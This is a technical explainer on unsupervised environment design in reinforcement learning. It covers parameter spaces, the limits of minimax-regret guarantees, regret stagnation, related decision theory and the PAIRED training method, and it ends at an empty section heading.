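# Zero-shot transfer of adversarially trained agents beyond the designer's parameter space

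## What is a parameterized environment space, and what counts as being outside it?

In unsupervised environment design (UED), an algorithm picks the environments in which a reinforcement-learning agent trains. A designer builds a simulator and leaves some of its settings open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze or the bends of a racing track. The algorithm repeatedly fills in those settings, usually in response to how the agent is doing. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed the approach under this name in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* and compared it with older ways of varying a simulator.

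A simulator can supply unlimited training data, but Jaques and Dennis (2021) point out in *PAIRED* that agents trained in one tend to do badly on tasks that differ even slightly from it. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that will pick objects out of a bin in a warehouse. The developer can easily say that the objects' positions vary, but it is much harder to say which arrangements the robot will meet, and how often, because objects can pile up in so many ways. UED therefore asks the developer only for a list of the things that vary.

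In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it gets an observation, takes an action and sometimes receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. In the experiments below, the policy is a neural network. The agent's return is the total reward over one episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. Training adjusts the network to increase the return. Many tasks are partially observable, meaning the agent sees only part of its situation. For example, someone walking through a hedge maze can't see the whole maze and has to remember which turns were dead ends.

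### An environment with free parameters

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a set of observations O. A transition function gives the probabilities of the next state after each action, an observation function determines what the agent sees in each state, and a reward function attaches a number to each state. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, shrinks later rewards. If a policy π collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on up to a final step T, its return is

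U(π) = Σ γᵗ rₜ, summed over t from 0 to T.

Dennis and colleagues add a set Θ of free parameters to a POMDP and call the result an underspecified POMDP. The transition function then depends on the current state, the action and the parameter setting θ. Fixing θ gives an ordinary POMDP. This fully specified environment is called a level, and the parameter space Θ is the set of all levels that the free parameters can describe. Strictly, the definition allows the parameters to change at every time step, so a level is a sequence of settings. This matters for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because an adversary applies a new force to its joints at each step. In a maze, the walls stay fixed for the episode, so a single setting is enough.

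Θ is the set of allowed levels. The designer specifies what may vary and within what limits, but attaches no probabilities, so something else has to decide which levels the agent encounters. Everything else stays the same from level to level, including the available actions, the observation format, and the reward rule. These fixed elements determine what kinds of novelty the space leaves out.

### The maze

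The field's standard example is a small maze that runs on MiniGrid, a toolkit for grid worlds. The grid measures 15 by 15 tiles, and a border of wall leaves 13 × 13 = 169 of them free. In the version by Dennis and colleagues, an adversary, which is a neural network, builds each level one object at a time. It places the agent first, then the goal, and then a block of wall with each of its next 50 actions. A block placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so a finished maze holds at most 50 blocks and often fewer. Fifty random placements would cover about 43 different tiles on average. The agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks can be arranged into between 10⁴⁷ and 10⁴⁸ levels, not counting the agent's starting direction.

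The agent sees a window of 5 by 5 tiles and a number for the direction it faces. Since most of the maze is out of view, its network has a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from one step to the next. If the agent reaches the goal at step M of an episode limited to T steps, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, which is higher for quicker routes. Otherwise it receives zero.

The same grid can be parameterized in other ways. Dennis and colleagues also tried an adversary that goes through all 169 tiles in order and chooses the agent, the goal, a block or nothing for each one. This adversary could fill the grid completely, but agents trained with it did much worse. The average length of the paths they solved was about 2 steps, against about 15 with the version described above. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, from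 which the agent cannot learn and the adversary gets no signal. A larger Θ is therefore not always better for training, because the choice of parameters affects which levels a generator is likely to produce early in training, as well as which levels are possible.

Later work kept the grid but changed the limit on blocks. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) reports experiments with budgets of 25 and 50 blocks, and *TRACED* (2025) allows up to 60. Each limit defines a different parameter space, although the mazes look similar and the test mazes stay largely the same.

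### Three rules for choosing levels

A designer who knows which levels are possible but not how probable each one is faces what decision theorists call a decision under ignorance. Dennis and colleagues match three ways of choosing training levels to three classical rules for making such decisions, using the terminology of the mathematician John Milnor.

Domain randomization (DR) draws levels from a fixed distribution, usually uniform over the parameters, regardless of the agent. The agent learns to do well on average. DR corresponds to the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Laplace and consists of treating all cases as equally likely when there is no reason to think one is more likely than another.

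In minimax training, an adversary searches for the level on which the current policy gets its lowest return. An agent that does as well as it can against this adversary follows Abraham Wald's maximin principle, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

The third approach looks for the level with the highest regret. Regret is the best return any policy could get on a level minus the return the agent's policy gets there:

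Regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U^θ(π′) − U^θ(π),

where U^θ is the return on level θ. A minimax-regret policy is one whose largest regret over Θ is as small as possible, and the rule is Leonard Savage's. Nobody can work out the best possible return on every level of a large space, so the training methods estimate it. Dennis and colleagues do this by sending a second agent through the same level and comparing the two returns.

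Two small examples from their appendix, with payoffs chosen for the purpose, show how the rules can pick different policies. Suppose policy A returns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B returns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximin picks A because its worst case is 0 and B's is −1, even though this gives up 100 points on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other. Minimax regret picks B because B can fall short of the better policy by only 1, while A can fall short by 100. The uniform average also favors B here.

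Suppose there are five levels and a score of 75 or more counts as success. A steady policy scores 75 on every level, while each of five rivals scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. Each rival averages 80, so a designer who maximizes the uniform average would choose one of them, even though it fails completely on one level. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, because its regret never exceeds 25, while each rival has a regret of 100 on the level it fails. Maximin also selects the steady policy in this case. Whether the average or the worst case is the better guide depends on how bad a failure is, which the mathematics can't determine. Someone who will face the five levels equally often and cares only about total points should choose a rival.

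Maximin has a more basic problem in the maze. Leaving aside the discount, the agent earns at least 0.1 for solving a maze and 0 for failing. Under minimax training, the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's return, so an unreachable goal guarantees the adversary its maximum reward. The agent moves only along rows and columns, so the adversary can seal off a goal with two blocks in a corner, three against the border, or four in the open, well within even the 25-block budget.

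Every policy returns 0 on a sealed maze, so the agent can't tell better actions from worse ones. Unsolvable mazes also undermine the maximin objective itself. If Θ contains even one, every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and maximin ranks a skilled navigator equal to an agent that spins in place. Regret avoids this problem because the best possible return on a sealed maze is also 0, which makes the regret 0. Regret is also close to 0 on an easy maze that the agent already solves by a short route. It is high on levels that some policy can solve but the agent cannot yet.

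The training results support this. In the maze, Dennis and colleagues found that minimax-trained agents solved paths about as long as DR agents did, while agents trained with the regret-based method solved increasingly long paths. In the hopper experiment, they raised the limit on the adversary's forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary reached the full limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The regret-based adversary could use the same forces but kept the task feasible.

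DR also has a weakness, since scattered blocks seldom line up into walls and corridors. How much this matters depends on the parameter space. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* reports that with a budget of 50 blocks, random sampling produced more structured mazes and policies that performed well on the test mazes, and the advantage of the more elaborate methods shrank. Comparisons between training methods therefore depend partly on Θ, and a result from the 25-block space may not hold in the 50-block one.

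### Three ways for a level to be new

Zero-shot transfer is performance on a level not used in training, with no further training on it. The definition does not specify how the test level differs from the training levels or how the researchers chose the agent they tested. For their transfer experiments, Dennis and colleagues chose the training settings using a validation set that contained another maze, another labyrinth, a layout of nine rooms, and mazes with 5 and 40 blocks. The agents did not train on any of these levels, and none of them was a final test level. Still, the selection favoured agents that cope with hand-drawn mazes, so although the transfer was zero-shot, the procedure as a whole was not independent of the kind of level used in the final test.

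Test levels can be new in three quite different ways.

An unlikely level lies inside the parameter space, but the training generator would almost never produce it. One example is the Four Rooms maze, in which a cross of walls divides the grid into four rooms, with a doorway in each arm. On the 13 by 13 area, the cross covers 25 tiles, four of which are doorways, so it needs 21 blocks, which is within every budget above. But there are roughly 3 × 10²⁶ ways to put 21 blocks on 169 tiles, and the 50-block experiments in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* ran for 500 million steps, so each run could include at most 500 million levels. Every particular scatter of 21 blocks is just as improbable as the cross, but random scatters are much like one another and do not resemble Four Rooms even loosely.

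An out-of-range level uses the familiar elements but exceeds the limits of the parameters. Large mazes are the clearest maze examples. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) defines test mazes of 21 by 21, 51 by 51 and 101 by 101 tiles, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) tests agents trained on a 15 by 15 grid in the two larger sizes. These mazes still consist of walls, corridors and a goal, but the 51 by 51 maze has more than eleven times the area of the training grid, and changing the block positions cannot make that grid bigger.

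A new-feature level varies something that the parameters never varied. A hypothetical example is a maze with a locked door across the only corridor and a key in a side passage. According to its documentation, *AMaze*, a reimplementation of the maze environment, includes actions for picking up, dropping and toggling objects only for compatibility with the original toolkit. The navigation mazes use only turning left, turning right and moving forward, so no level an adversary could choose from Θ would give the agent a reason to pick anything up. The hopper experiment included a test of this type. The adversary varied the forces on the joints in training, and the researchers then changed the robot's mass and the friction of the ground.

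The last two kinds can be hard to separate. One could treat friction as a parameter whose training range was a single value, so that any change in friction would count as out-of-range. The distinction is still useful because an agent trained on many small mazes practices the skills it needs in a large one, while an agent trained with one fixed friction gets no practice at adjusting to another.

The research literature mostly labels all of this "out of distribution" (OOD), but applies the label inconsistently. Dennis and colleagues call Four Rooms a within-distribution test with a configuration that random sampling is unlikely to generate, while *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* lists a Four Rooms environment among its OOD mazes. Dennis and colleagues also describe a test maze with 50 blocks as out of distribution because the agents did not experience that number of blocks in training,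 although their adversary can place exactly 50 if no two coincide. Both of these test mazes lie inside Θ. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, uses the term for both hand-designed arenas of a laser-tag game and Formula 1 tracks. Read literally, the label is defensible in most of these cases because it refers to the distribution of training levels, but it does not distinguish levels far out in the tail of that distribution from levels outside it altogether.

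The difference between an unlikely level and one outside Θ matters because the minimax-regret theorems concern the largest regret over Θ. That maximum doesn't depend on how probable each level is, so Four Rooms counts as much as any common maze, whereas in a uniform average it counts for almost nothing. Unlikely levels are therefore where there is good reason to expect a worst-case policy to do better than an average-case one. Levels outside Θ are not included in the maximum. A policy could have the smallest possible worst-case regret over all 15 by 15 mazes and still fail on every 51 by 51 maze, or at every locked door, without contradicting any theorem. If agents do well on such levels, there must be another explanation, such as how the network learns or what the two sets of levels have in common.

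### Which side of the line is the Labyrinth on?

For some test levels, it is hard to tell by eye whether they fall inside the parameter space. The best example is the Labyrinth of Dennis and colleagues, which is one of the hardest mazes in their test set and supplies much of the evidence for transfer. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* describes it as a spiral. It has the same blocks and goal as the training mazes, so the open question is whether the generator has enough blocks to build it.

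Geometry gives a fair estimate of the number of blocks if corridors and walls are each one tile wide, as is usual for mazes on small grids. On the 13 by 13 area, such a maze has 7 × 7 = 49 corridor cells, one on every other tile in each direction. Joining them without loops takes 48 openings between neighbouring cells, which makes 97 open tiles and leaves 169 − 97 = 72 blocks. Each loop reduces the count by one block. If the Labyrinth consists of three nested square rings of wall with a single gap in each, the rings take 40 + 24 + 8 = 72 tiles, and the gaps reduce this to 69 blocks. Counting the blocks in the public code's layout file could change the estimate by a few, or by more if the assumption about widths is wrong.

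Blocks can be counted the same way in other test mazes. If a doorway joins every pair of adjoining rooms in Sixteen Rooms, the maze needs 45 blocks, because its three walls in each direction cover 69 tiles and 24 of those tiles are doorways.

| Layout on the 13 by 13 area | Blocks needed | Budget of 25 | Budget of 50 | Budget of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, four doorways | 21 | inside | inside | inside |
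| Sixteen Rooms, 24 doorways | 45 | outside | inside | inside |
| Labyrinth, one-tile corridors | 69 to 72 | outside | outside | outside |

By this count, a generator limited to 25, 50 or even the 60 blocks of *TRACED* could not produce the Labyrinth. The level is therefore out of range, even though it is the right size and contains nothing unfamiliar. This result depends on the width of the corridors. A spiral with corridors two tiles wide needs only about 40 blocks, so it would be inside the 50-block space but outside the 25-block one.

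A maze with exactly one route between any two open tiles needs at least 48 blocks in a 13 by 13 area, however its corridors are laid out. The area contains 312 links between neighbouring tiles, and each block removes at most four of them, so at least 312 − 4k links remain after placing k blocks. A layout without loops on the 169 − k open tiles can have at most 168 − k links. Hence 312 − 4k ≤ 168 − k, which gives k ≥ 48. A 25-block generator therefore cannot build any maze of this type. The procedurally generated PerfectMaze tests consist of such mazes, so success on them after 25-block training is success outside Θ, whatever the size of the grid.

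Sixteen Rooms is inside the parameter space under one of the two budgets and outside it under the other, so the same test result can be evidence about unlikely levels in one experiment and about out-of-range levels in another. The Labyrinth, which is otherwise outside, would be inside under the tile-by-tile adversary that Dennis and colleagues tried and abandoned, because that adversary could place a block on any tile. The guarantee would then have covered the Labyrinth, but agents hardly learned to navigate in that parameter space.

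## What does the minimax-regret guarantee promise, and where does it stop?

Two theorems by Dennis and colleagues are the basis for expecting worst-case training to produce robust agents. One describes what a minimax-regret policy achieves, and the other gives conditions under which training ends with such a policy. Both theorems cover only the levels in Θ, and their conditions are stricter than they first appear.

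### Success wherever success is possible

Suppose every return an agent can get counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max. The theorem requires the gap between the worst success and the best failure, S_min − F_max, to be wider than both the spread of the successes and the spread of the failures. It also requires that a single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, every minimax-regret policy also succeeds on all of those levels.

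Let π* be a policy that succeeds on every solvable level. π* and the best policy for a given level both succeed if the level is solvable and both fail if it isn't, so their returns differ by less than C in either case. The maximum regret of π* is therefore below C, and a minimax-regret policy's maximum regret can't be larger. But any policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, because the best policy gets at least S_min and a failing policy gets at most F_max. So a minimax-regret policy never fails on a solvable level.

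The two payoff examples from the same paper meet these conditions, with successes between 75 and 100 and failures between −1 and 0. In the two-level example, maximin selects a policy that fails on a solvable level, and in the five-level example, uniform averaging does the same. Changing the weights would not make averaging select the steady policy, which scores 75. The five rivals' scores average 80 on each level, so under any distribution over the levels at least one rival has an expected score of 80 or more.

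The standard maze reward does not meet the conditions. Rewards for success span a range of 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure, and discounting shrinks that gap further. Suppose a thorough explorer earns 0.40 on a maze whose best possible return is 0.95, and 0.30 on a longer maze whose best is 0.50. A hasty agent earns 0.90 on the first maze and fails on the second. The explorer's largest regret is 0.55 and the hasty agent's is 0.50, so the hasty agent is the minimax-regret choice, even though it fails on the second maze. A reward of 1 for any success and 0 for any failure would meet the conditions, but it would give the agent little incentive to finish quickly.

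Recent papers still limit the guarantee to environments that satisfy the reward conditions. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states that an agent at equilibrium in such an environment must be able to solve all solvable levels.

### What equilibrium adds

The other theorem concerns the training game between the agent being trained, a second agent that attempts the same levels, and the adversary that builds them. The adversary and the second agent share the objective of maximizing the second agent's score minus the first's. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem makes the slightly stronger assumption that the adversary and the second agent could not gain even by changing their strategies together. These two then act as a single opponent in a zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem implies that the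 trained agent plays a minimax-regret policy.

The extra condition excludes some useless equilibria. Suppose the adversary always builds a sealed maze and both agents spin in place. Neither agent can gain by moving, since the goal is unreachable, and the adversary can't gain by opening the maze, since both agents would still score zero. This is a Nash equilibrium, although neither agent has learned anything. It disappears once the adversary and the second agent can change together, because the adversary could open the maze while the second agent walks to the goal. Without the condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the trained agent does at least as well as the second agent on every level, which is also true when both agents spin in place.

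In general, the minimax theorem requires that players be allowed to randomize, but the result about success no longer holds when they do. In the five-level example, an agent that picks one of the five rivals at random has an expected return of 80 on every level. Its largest regret is 20, compared with 25 for the steady policy, so the random mixture is better by minimax regret even though it fails on each level one time in five. The proof no longer works because an average return can lie between the success range and the failure range. This limitation is relevant to trained agents because their networks output probabilities over actions.

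A weaker bound does hold. Let R be the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. On a solvable, deterministic level, a policy that fails with probability q has regret of at least qC, so a minimax-regret policy fails with probability at most R/C. In the five-level example, this bound allows a failure rate of up to 27 percent. If one policy is optimal on every level, R is zero and a minimax-regret policy never fails on a solvable level.

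Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues note that multi-agent learning may not converge, and *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, which extends the equilibrium result to methods that replay stored levels, does not guarantee convergence either. In practice the algorithms also use estimates of regret, so even a training run that converges may have optimized a different objective.

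### Every level means every level in Θ

Like the largest regret, "wherever success is possible" refers only to levels in Θ. If we change what a minimax-regret policy does after sequences of observations that no level in Θ can produce, its return on every level in Θ stays the same. It is therefore still a minimax-regret policy, however harmful the change is outside Θ. For example, if no level in Θ contains a locked door, the altered agent could stand still forever whenever it sees one.

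For out-of-range levels, the theorems stop constraining the agent's behavior partway through the episode. In the Labyrinth of Dennis and colleagues, this happens once the agent has seen more blocks than the budget allows. Until then, its observations could also have come from a training maze, so changing its behavior could raise its regret inside Θ.

Adding a level to Θ can also change which policy is best on the old levels. Suppose there are two policies and three possible levels:

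| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of policy A | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Return of policy B | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Regret of policy A | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Regret of policy B | 40 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer lists only levels 1 and 2, the largest regrets are 20 for A and 40 for B, so minimax regret selects A. Adding level 3 raises A's largest regret to 80 and leaves B's at 40, so minimax regret selects B, even though the returns on levels 1 and 2 have not changed. If the agent trains on the two-level list and then meets level 3, it earns nothing there, while B would have earned 80.

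Randomizing reduces the reversal but does not remove it. Suppose the agent plays A with probability p. Its regret is 40(1 − p) on level 1 and 20p on level 2. The larger of the two is minimized at p = 2/3, where both are 13.3. On level 3, the agent's regret is 80p. Including that level changes the best choice to p = 1/3, with a largest regret of 26.7. An agent trained on only the first two levels would play A two-thirds of the time and have a regret of 53.3 on level 3, four times the bound it was trained to meet.

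The uniform average and maximin share this dependence. The uniform average also switches from A to B when level 3 is added. B is the maximin choice both times, but adding a level on which B does badly enough would reverse that choice.

### Levels below the maximum

Even within Θ, a bound on the largest regret can guarantee little about most levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with T-mazes, in which the agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right without seeing which end of the crossbar holds the goal. It earns 1 for turning toward the goal and −1 for turning away.

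On each T-maze, a policy that turns toward the goal earns the best possible return, which is 1. No single policy can do this on both mazes, since they look identical. An agent that turns left with probability q has a regret of 2(1 − q) when the goal is on the left and 2q when it is on the right. Its worst-case regret is lowest when it turns left or right with equal probability, which gives a regret of 1 on each maze. Regret is called irreducible when it remains even for the best policy because the agent can't tell which level it is on.

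*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that, for any distribution over levels, a policy's expected regret equals its shortfall in expected return against the best single policy for that distribution, plus the irreducible regret. Training can reduce only the shortfall. If the two T-mazes come up equally often, every way of turning has an expected return of 0, so the shortfall is zero for every policy and the whole expected regret of 1 is irreducible.

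If Θ also includes ordinary mazes, with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, regret on them can never exceed 0.9. Any policy that tosses a coin in the T-mazes therefore has a largest regret of exactly 1 and is a minimax-regret policy, whether it solves every ordinary maze or none. The criterion doesn't distinguish between these policies, though a designer would rank them very differently. Once the game reaches equilibrium, the adversary, which looks for the highest regret, keeps sending the agent to the T-mazes, where there is nothing left to learn. The agent then gets no practice on the levels where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation.

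The proposed remedy is a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. The procedure first solves the ordinary minimax-regret game. It then sets aside the levels the adversary uses at equilibrium and fixes the policy's behavior after every sequence of observations and actions that can occur on them. Next it solves a new minimax-regret game over the remaining levels, where the agent can change only behavior that is not yet fixed. It repeats these steps until an adversary has used every level in Θ.

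Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the rest. The final policy is therefore a minimax-regret policy over all of Θ. It also behaves like a Bayesian agent in every situation it can reach, taking actions that are optimal for some belief about which level it is on, updated by Bayes' rule.

Applying minimax regret afresh at each point in an episode fails, as a betting example in their appendix shows. An agent receives a signal that identifies which of two levels it is on with 99 percent accuracy, then must bet $100 on the level. Following the signal has an expected gain of $98 on either level, so its regret is $2. If the agent instead recalculates after seeing the signal, treating both levels as possible and ignoring the odds, its safest choice is to bet at random. Measured from the start of the episode,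 that policy has a regret of $100. The refinement avoids this problem because it changes behavior only where the earlier rounds left the choice open.

The ReMiDi algorithm approximates the procedure with several buffers of levels. It fills one buffer with high-regret levels and trains on it for a fixed time, then starts another. It excludes from the new buffer any level on which the agent's observations entirely match those from a level in an earlier buffer. The main comparison is with Robust PLR, which generates random levels, stores those with high regret and trains only on the stored ones. In the simpler settings, both methods used exact regret, so errors in estimating regret can't explain the difference there.

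The first test had six levels, two actions and a single decision. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret brought the regret to zero on every level. In a second version, the levels shared observations in pairs. The rewards were 1 or −1 in one pair, while each of the other two pairs combined a level worth ±0.1 with one worth ±0.7. The first pair has an irreducible regret of 1. In each of the others, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.175, but a minimax-regret policy can have a regret of up to 1. The ordinary adversary soon sampled only the first pair, where regret was highest, and the agent's regret on the other two stayed above the minimum. ReMiDi reached the minimum on all three pairs.

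In the maze experiments, half of the randomly generated levels were T-mazes. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on the standard test mazes, while ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the tests. In another version, half of the generated levels blanked out the agent's view. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on these levels, yet its agent still solved many test mazes when it could see, though fewer than ReMiDi's. The guarantee gave no reason to expect this, so an agent can still perform well where the guarantee doesn't promise that it will.

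The clearest example is a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the agent sees which lever is correct and earns 1 for pulling it or −1 for pulling another. On the rest the answer is hidden and the rewards are 10 and −10. A random guess on a hidden level has an expected return of about −9.7, while the best possible return is 10, so the irreducible regret is about 19.7. The worst possible regret on a visible level is only 2, so an agent can fully satisfy minimax regret even if it always pulls the wrong lever on visible levels. ReMiDi and Robust PLR both solved about 1 in 64 of the hidden levels, as expected by chance. On the visible levels, ReMiDi was always right and Robust PLR was close to random.

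The last experiment used four simulated robots. On one type of level, a robot had to walk forward while the level rescaled its actions. On the other type, it had to guess the correct sign of one action. A correct guess earned a reward of 10,000, a wrong one earned −10,000, and the episode then ended. The researchers then tested walking with no disturbance. The table gives the average returns over ten training runs and includes a baseline that stores the levels with the lowest returns.

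| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest-return levels | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built all of these environments to have high irreducible regret, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are imperfect, which happens to keep the adversary from fixating on levels where regret can't be reduced. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation worse. Ordinary mazes have some irreducible regret, since the best policy for a given maze goes straight to the goal while a real agent has to search for it.

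ReMiDi requires knowing which observations are possible on the earlier levels, and a complete solution could take as many rounds as there are levels. The experiments used two to four buffers. More fundamentally, the refinement applies only within Θ. The procedure stops once it has covered every level in Θ, so the agent's behavior remains as unconstrained as before after any observation that no level in Θ can produce.

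### Small worlds and unlisted states

Decision theorists have long known that such rules need a complete list of possibilities. Leonard Savage, who proposed minimax regret in 1951, published a Bayesian theory of decision three years later in *The Foundations of Statistics*. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes the two proverbs Savage used to frame the approach. Savage summed up his own view, in which a person plans for every contingency in advance, as "Look before you leap" and the opposing view as "You can cross that bridge when you come to it."

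Savage called a situation whose structure is fully known a small world. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) reports that he thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply Bayesian decision theory anywhere else. Minimax regret doesn't need the probabilities of the possible states, but it still needs a full list of them. In UED, the small world is the parameter space Θ.

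Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared the rules for decisions under ignorance by the axioms they satisfy. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate the axioms and use a slightly modified set to single out minimax regret. One axiom requires that an option that is better in every state rank higher. Another requirement, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls bonus invariance, is that adding the same bonus to every option in one state should not change the choice. Maximin, unlike minimax regret, violates this requirement. With only levels 1 and 2 in the example above, maximin chooses B, but it switches to A if every policy receives an extra 1,000 on level 2.

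Of the axioms Puppe and Schlag list, only Column Duplication deals with adding a state. It requires the ranking to stay the same when the new state has the same payoffs as an existing one. Level 3 duplicates neither level 1 nor level 2, so the switch from A to B violates none of the axioms. A designer can follow all of them and still choose a policy that one omitted level would have ruled out.

Immunity to duplicates is an advantage over DR. Drawing 50 block positions uniformly doesn't draw finished mazes uniformly, because some mazes result from more placement sequences than others. Such details affect an average but not a maximum. However, Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that this immunity has a drawback. Suppose option 1 gives 2 and 1 in two states, and option 2 gives 1 and 2. By symmetry they tie. If the second state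 is split into two copies, the payoffs become (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and the options must still tie under a rule that ignores duplicates. A third option with payoffs (2, 2, 1) ties with option 2 by symmetry, and so with option 1, even though it is never worse than option 1 and is better in the middle state.

Besides symmetry and indifference to duplicates, the argument assumes that ties are transitive and that adding an option does not change how the others compare. Minimax regret violates the last assumption. It also gives the odd result, because all three options have a maximum regret of 1. Regret stagnation is the same defect on a larger scale. A policy that guesses in T-mazes and solves ordinary mazes is never worse, and often better, than one that guesses in T-mazes and wanders in ordinary mazes, but minimax regret ranks the two equally.

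Choosing training levels more cleverly doesn't remove the need to specify a parameter space, Θ. Dennis and colleagues prove that, for a finite problem, almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies amounts to maximizing expected return under a distribution of levels that may depend on the policy. The main requirement is that a policy must rank below another if its best outcome is worse than the other's worst outcome. This result makes UED a very general framework, but all of these distributions are over Θ.

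In economics, *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models a decision maker whose list of possible states grows with new discoveries. New states take probability from the old ones in proportion, so the relative odds of the old states stay the same. Someone who gives levels 1 and 2 equal odds expects 65 from policy A and 55 from policy B. After discovering level 3, this person switches to B only if the new level's probability is above 1/9. A decision maker using minimax regret switches to B however unlikely level 3 is. This can be an advantage if the omitted level is important and a drawback if it almost never occurs, but both decision makers can respond only after the discovery.

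In later work, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that once seemed possible, and Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet describe and who assign a probability and a value to doing so. A cautious designer is in roughly the same position as those people, but a simulator can't generate a level that nobody can describe.

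Schipper distinguishes precisely between being unaware of an event and thinking it impossible. An event is null for a person if what would happen in it doesn't affect their choices. If a designer is sure that friction will never change, a change in friction is null, but constant friction is not. If another designer has never thought about friction, both events are null. The two designers would write down the same Θ and train the same agent, but only the first has made a judgment that someone else could check.

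### Can a rich space stand in for the real one?

One reply is that Θ doesn't have to contain the deployment levels, as long as it contains the features that make them hard. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* offers some support from car racing. Its generator draws tracks as smooth curves with at most 12 control points, too few to reproduce the Formula 1 tracks used in testing. But its random tracks sometimes include hairpin turns, or bend so sharply that the car sees another stretch of track running alongside. An agent that has handled these features in training may also handle them on the Formula 1 tracks.

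The argument is plausible, and it would explain why agents transfer to some out-of-range levels better than the theorems guarantee. But it assumes that an agent able to handle each feature can also handle many of them together, which the theorems don't establish. A driver who gets through any sharp bend 95 percent of the time would fail about 19 percent of the time on a training track with four such bends, and about 56 percent of the time on a test track with sixteen. The bound on regret over Θ doesn't cover the sixteen-bend track, even if the bends are identical. Large mazes raise the same problem, because the agent may be familiar with each view but has not had to remember so many dead ends.

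The reply also works only for features that someone has put into the generator. If every training track has the same grip, for example, adding more bends does not prepare a driver for ice. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* warns against expecting robust transfer when the levels in Θ are not sufficiently aligned with the target domain, and calls the choice of parameters an important open problem.

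Enlarging Θ can also weaken the guarantee. Adding levels can raise the smallest achievable worst-case regret but never lower it, because the maximum is taken over more levels. In the three-level example, it doubled from 13.3 to 26.7. In the lever game, a space with only visible answers has a minimax regret of zero, so an agent that meets the bound must pull the correct lever every time. Adding the hidden levels raises the bound to about 19.7, which an agent can meet while getting every visible answer wrong. Beukman and colleagues expect irreducible regret to matter more as designers move to more complex environments, which are the spaces this defense depends on.

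## How do the training methods search the parameter space?

The theorems assume an opponent that always finds the level with the highest regret. A real training method must search for such levels among about 10⁴⁷ mazes and can only estimate the regret on each. The methods differ mainly in where they get new levels and how they estimate regret.

### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues named their three-player method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, or PAIRED. The adversary is the generator, the agent being trained is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. One round of training has four steps:

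1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to decrease it.

PAIRED uses the antagonist's best return because comparing average returns can miss the protagonist's regret when the two agents are equally good. Suppose each agent plays a maze four times and solves it half the time on average, earning 0.9 when it does and 0 otherwise. If 0.9 is the best possible return, the protagonist's true regret is 0.45, but the difference between the two agents' averages would be about zero. The antagonist solves the maze at least once with probability 15/16, so subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best gives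 an estimate that averages about 0.39.

The estimate is still too low whenever the antagonist plays worse than the best policy would. It is zero if neither agent ever solves a maze, whether the maze is impossible or just hard, so the generator has to start with mazes that at least one agent can solve. The reward encourages this, since quick solutions earn more and the generator therefore gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Once the protagonist learns to solve these, the generator has to find harder ones.

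Dennis and colleagues also tested two versions without a fixed antagonist. In one, whichever of two agents did better on the level became the antagonist. In the other, the algorithm compared the best performance in a population with the population's average. Both versions produced simpler mazes and weaker transfer. The researchers connect this to their equilibrium theorem, which requires coordination that is impossible if the antagonist keeps changing.

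### Prioritized level replay

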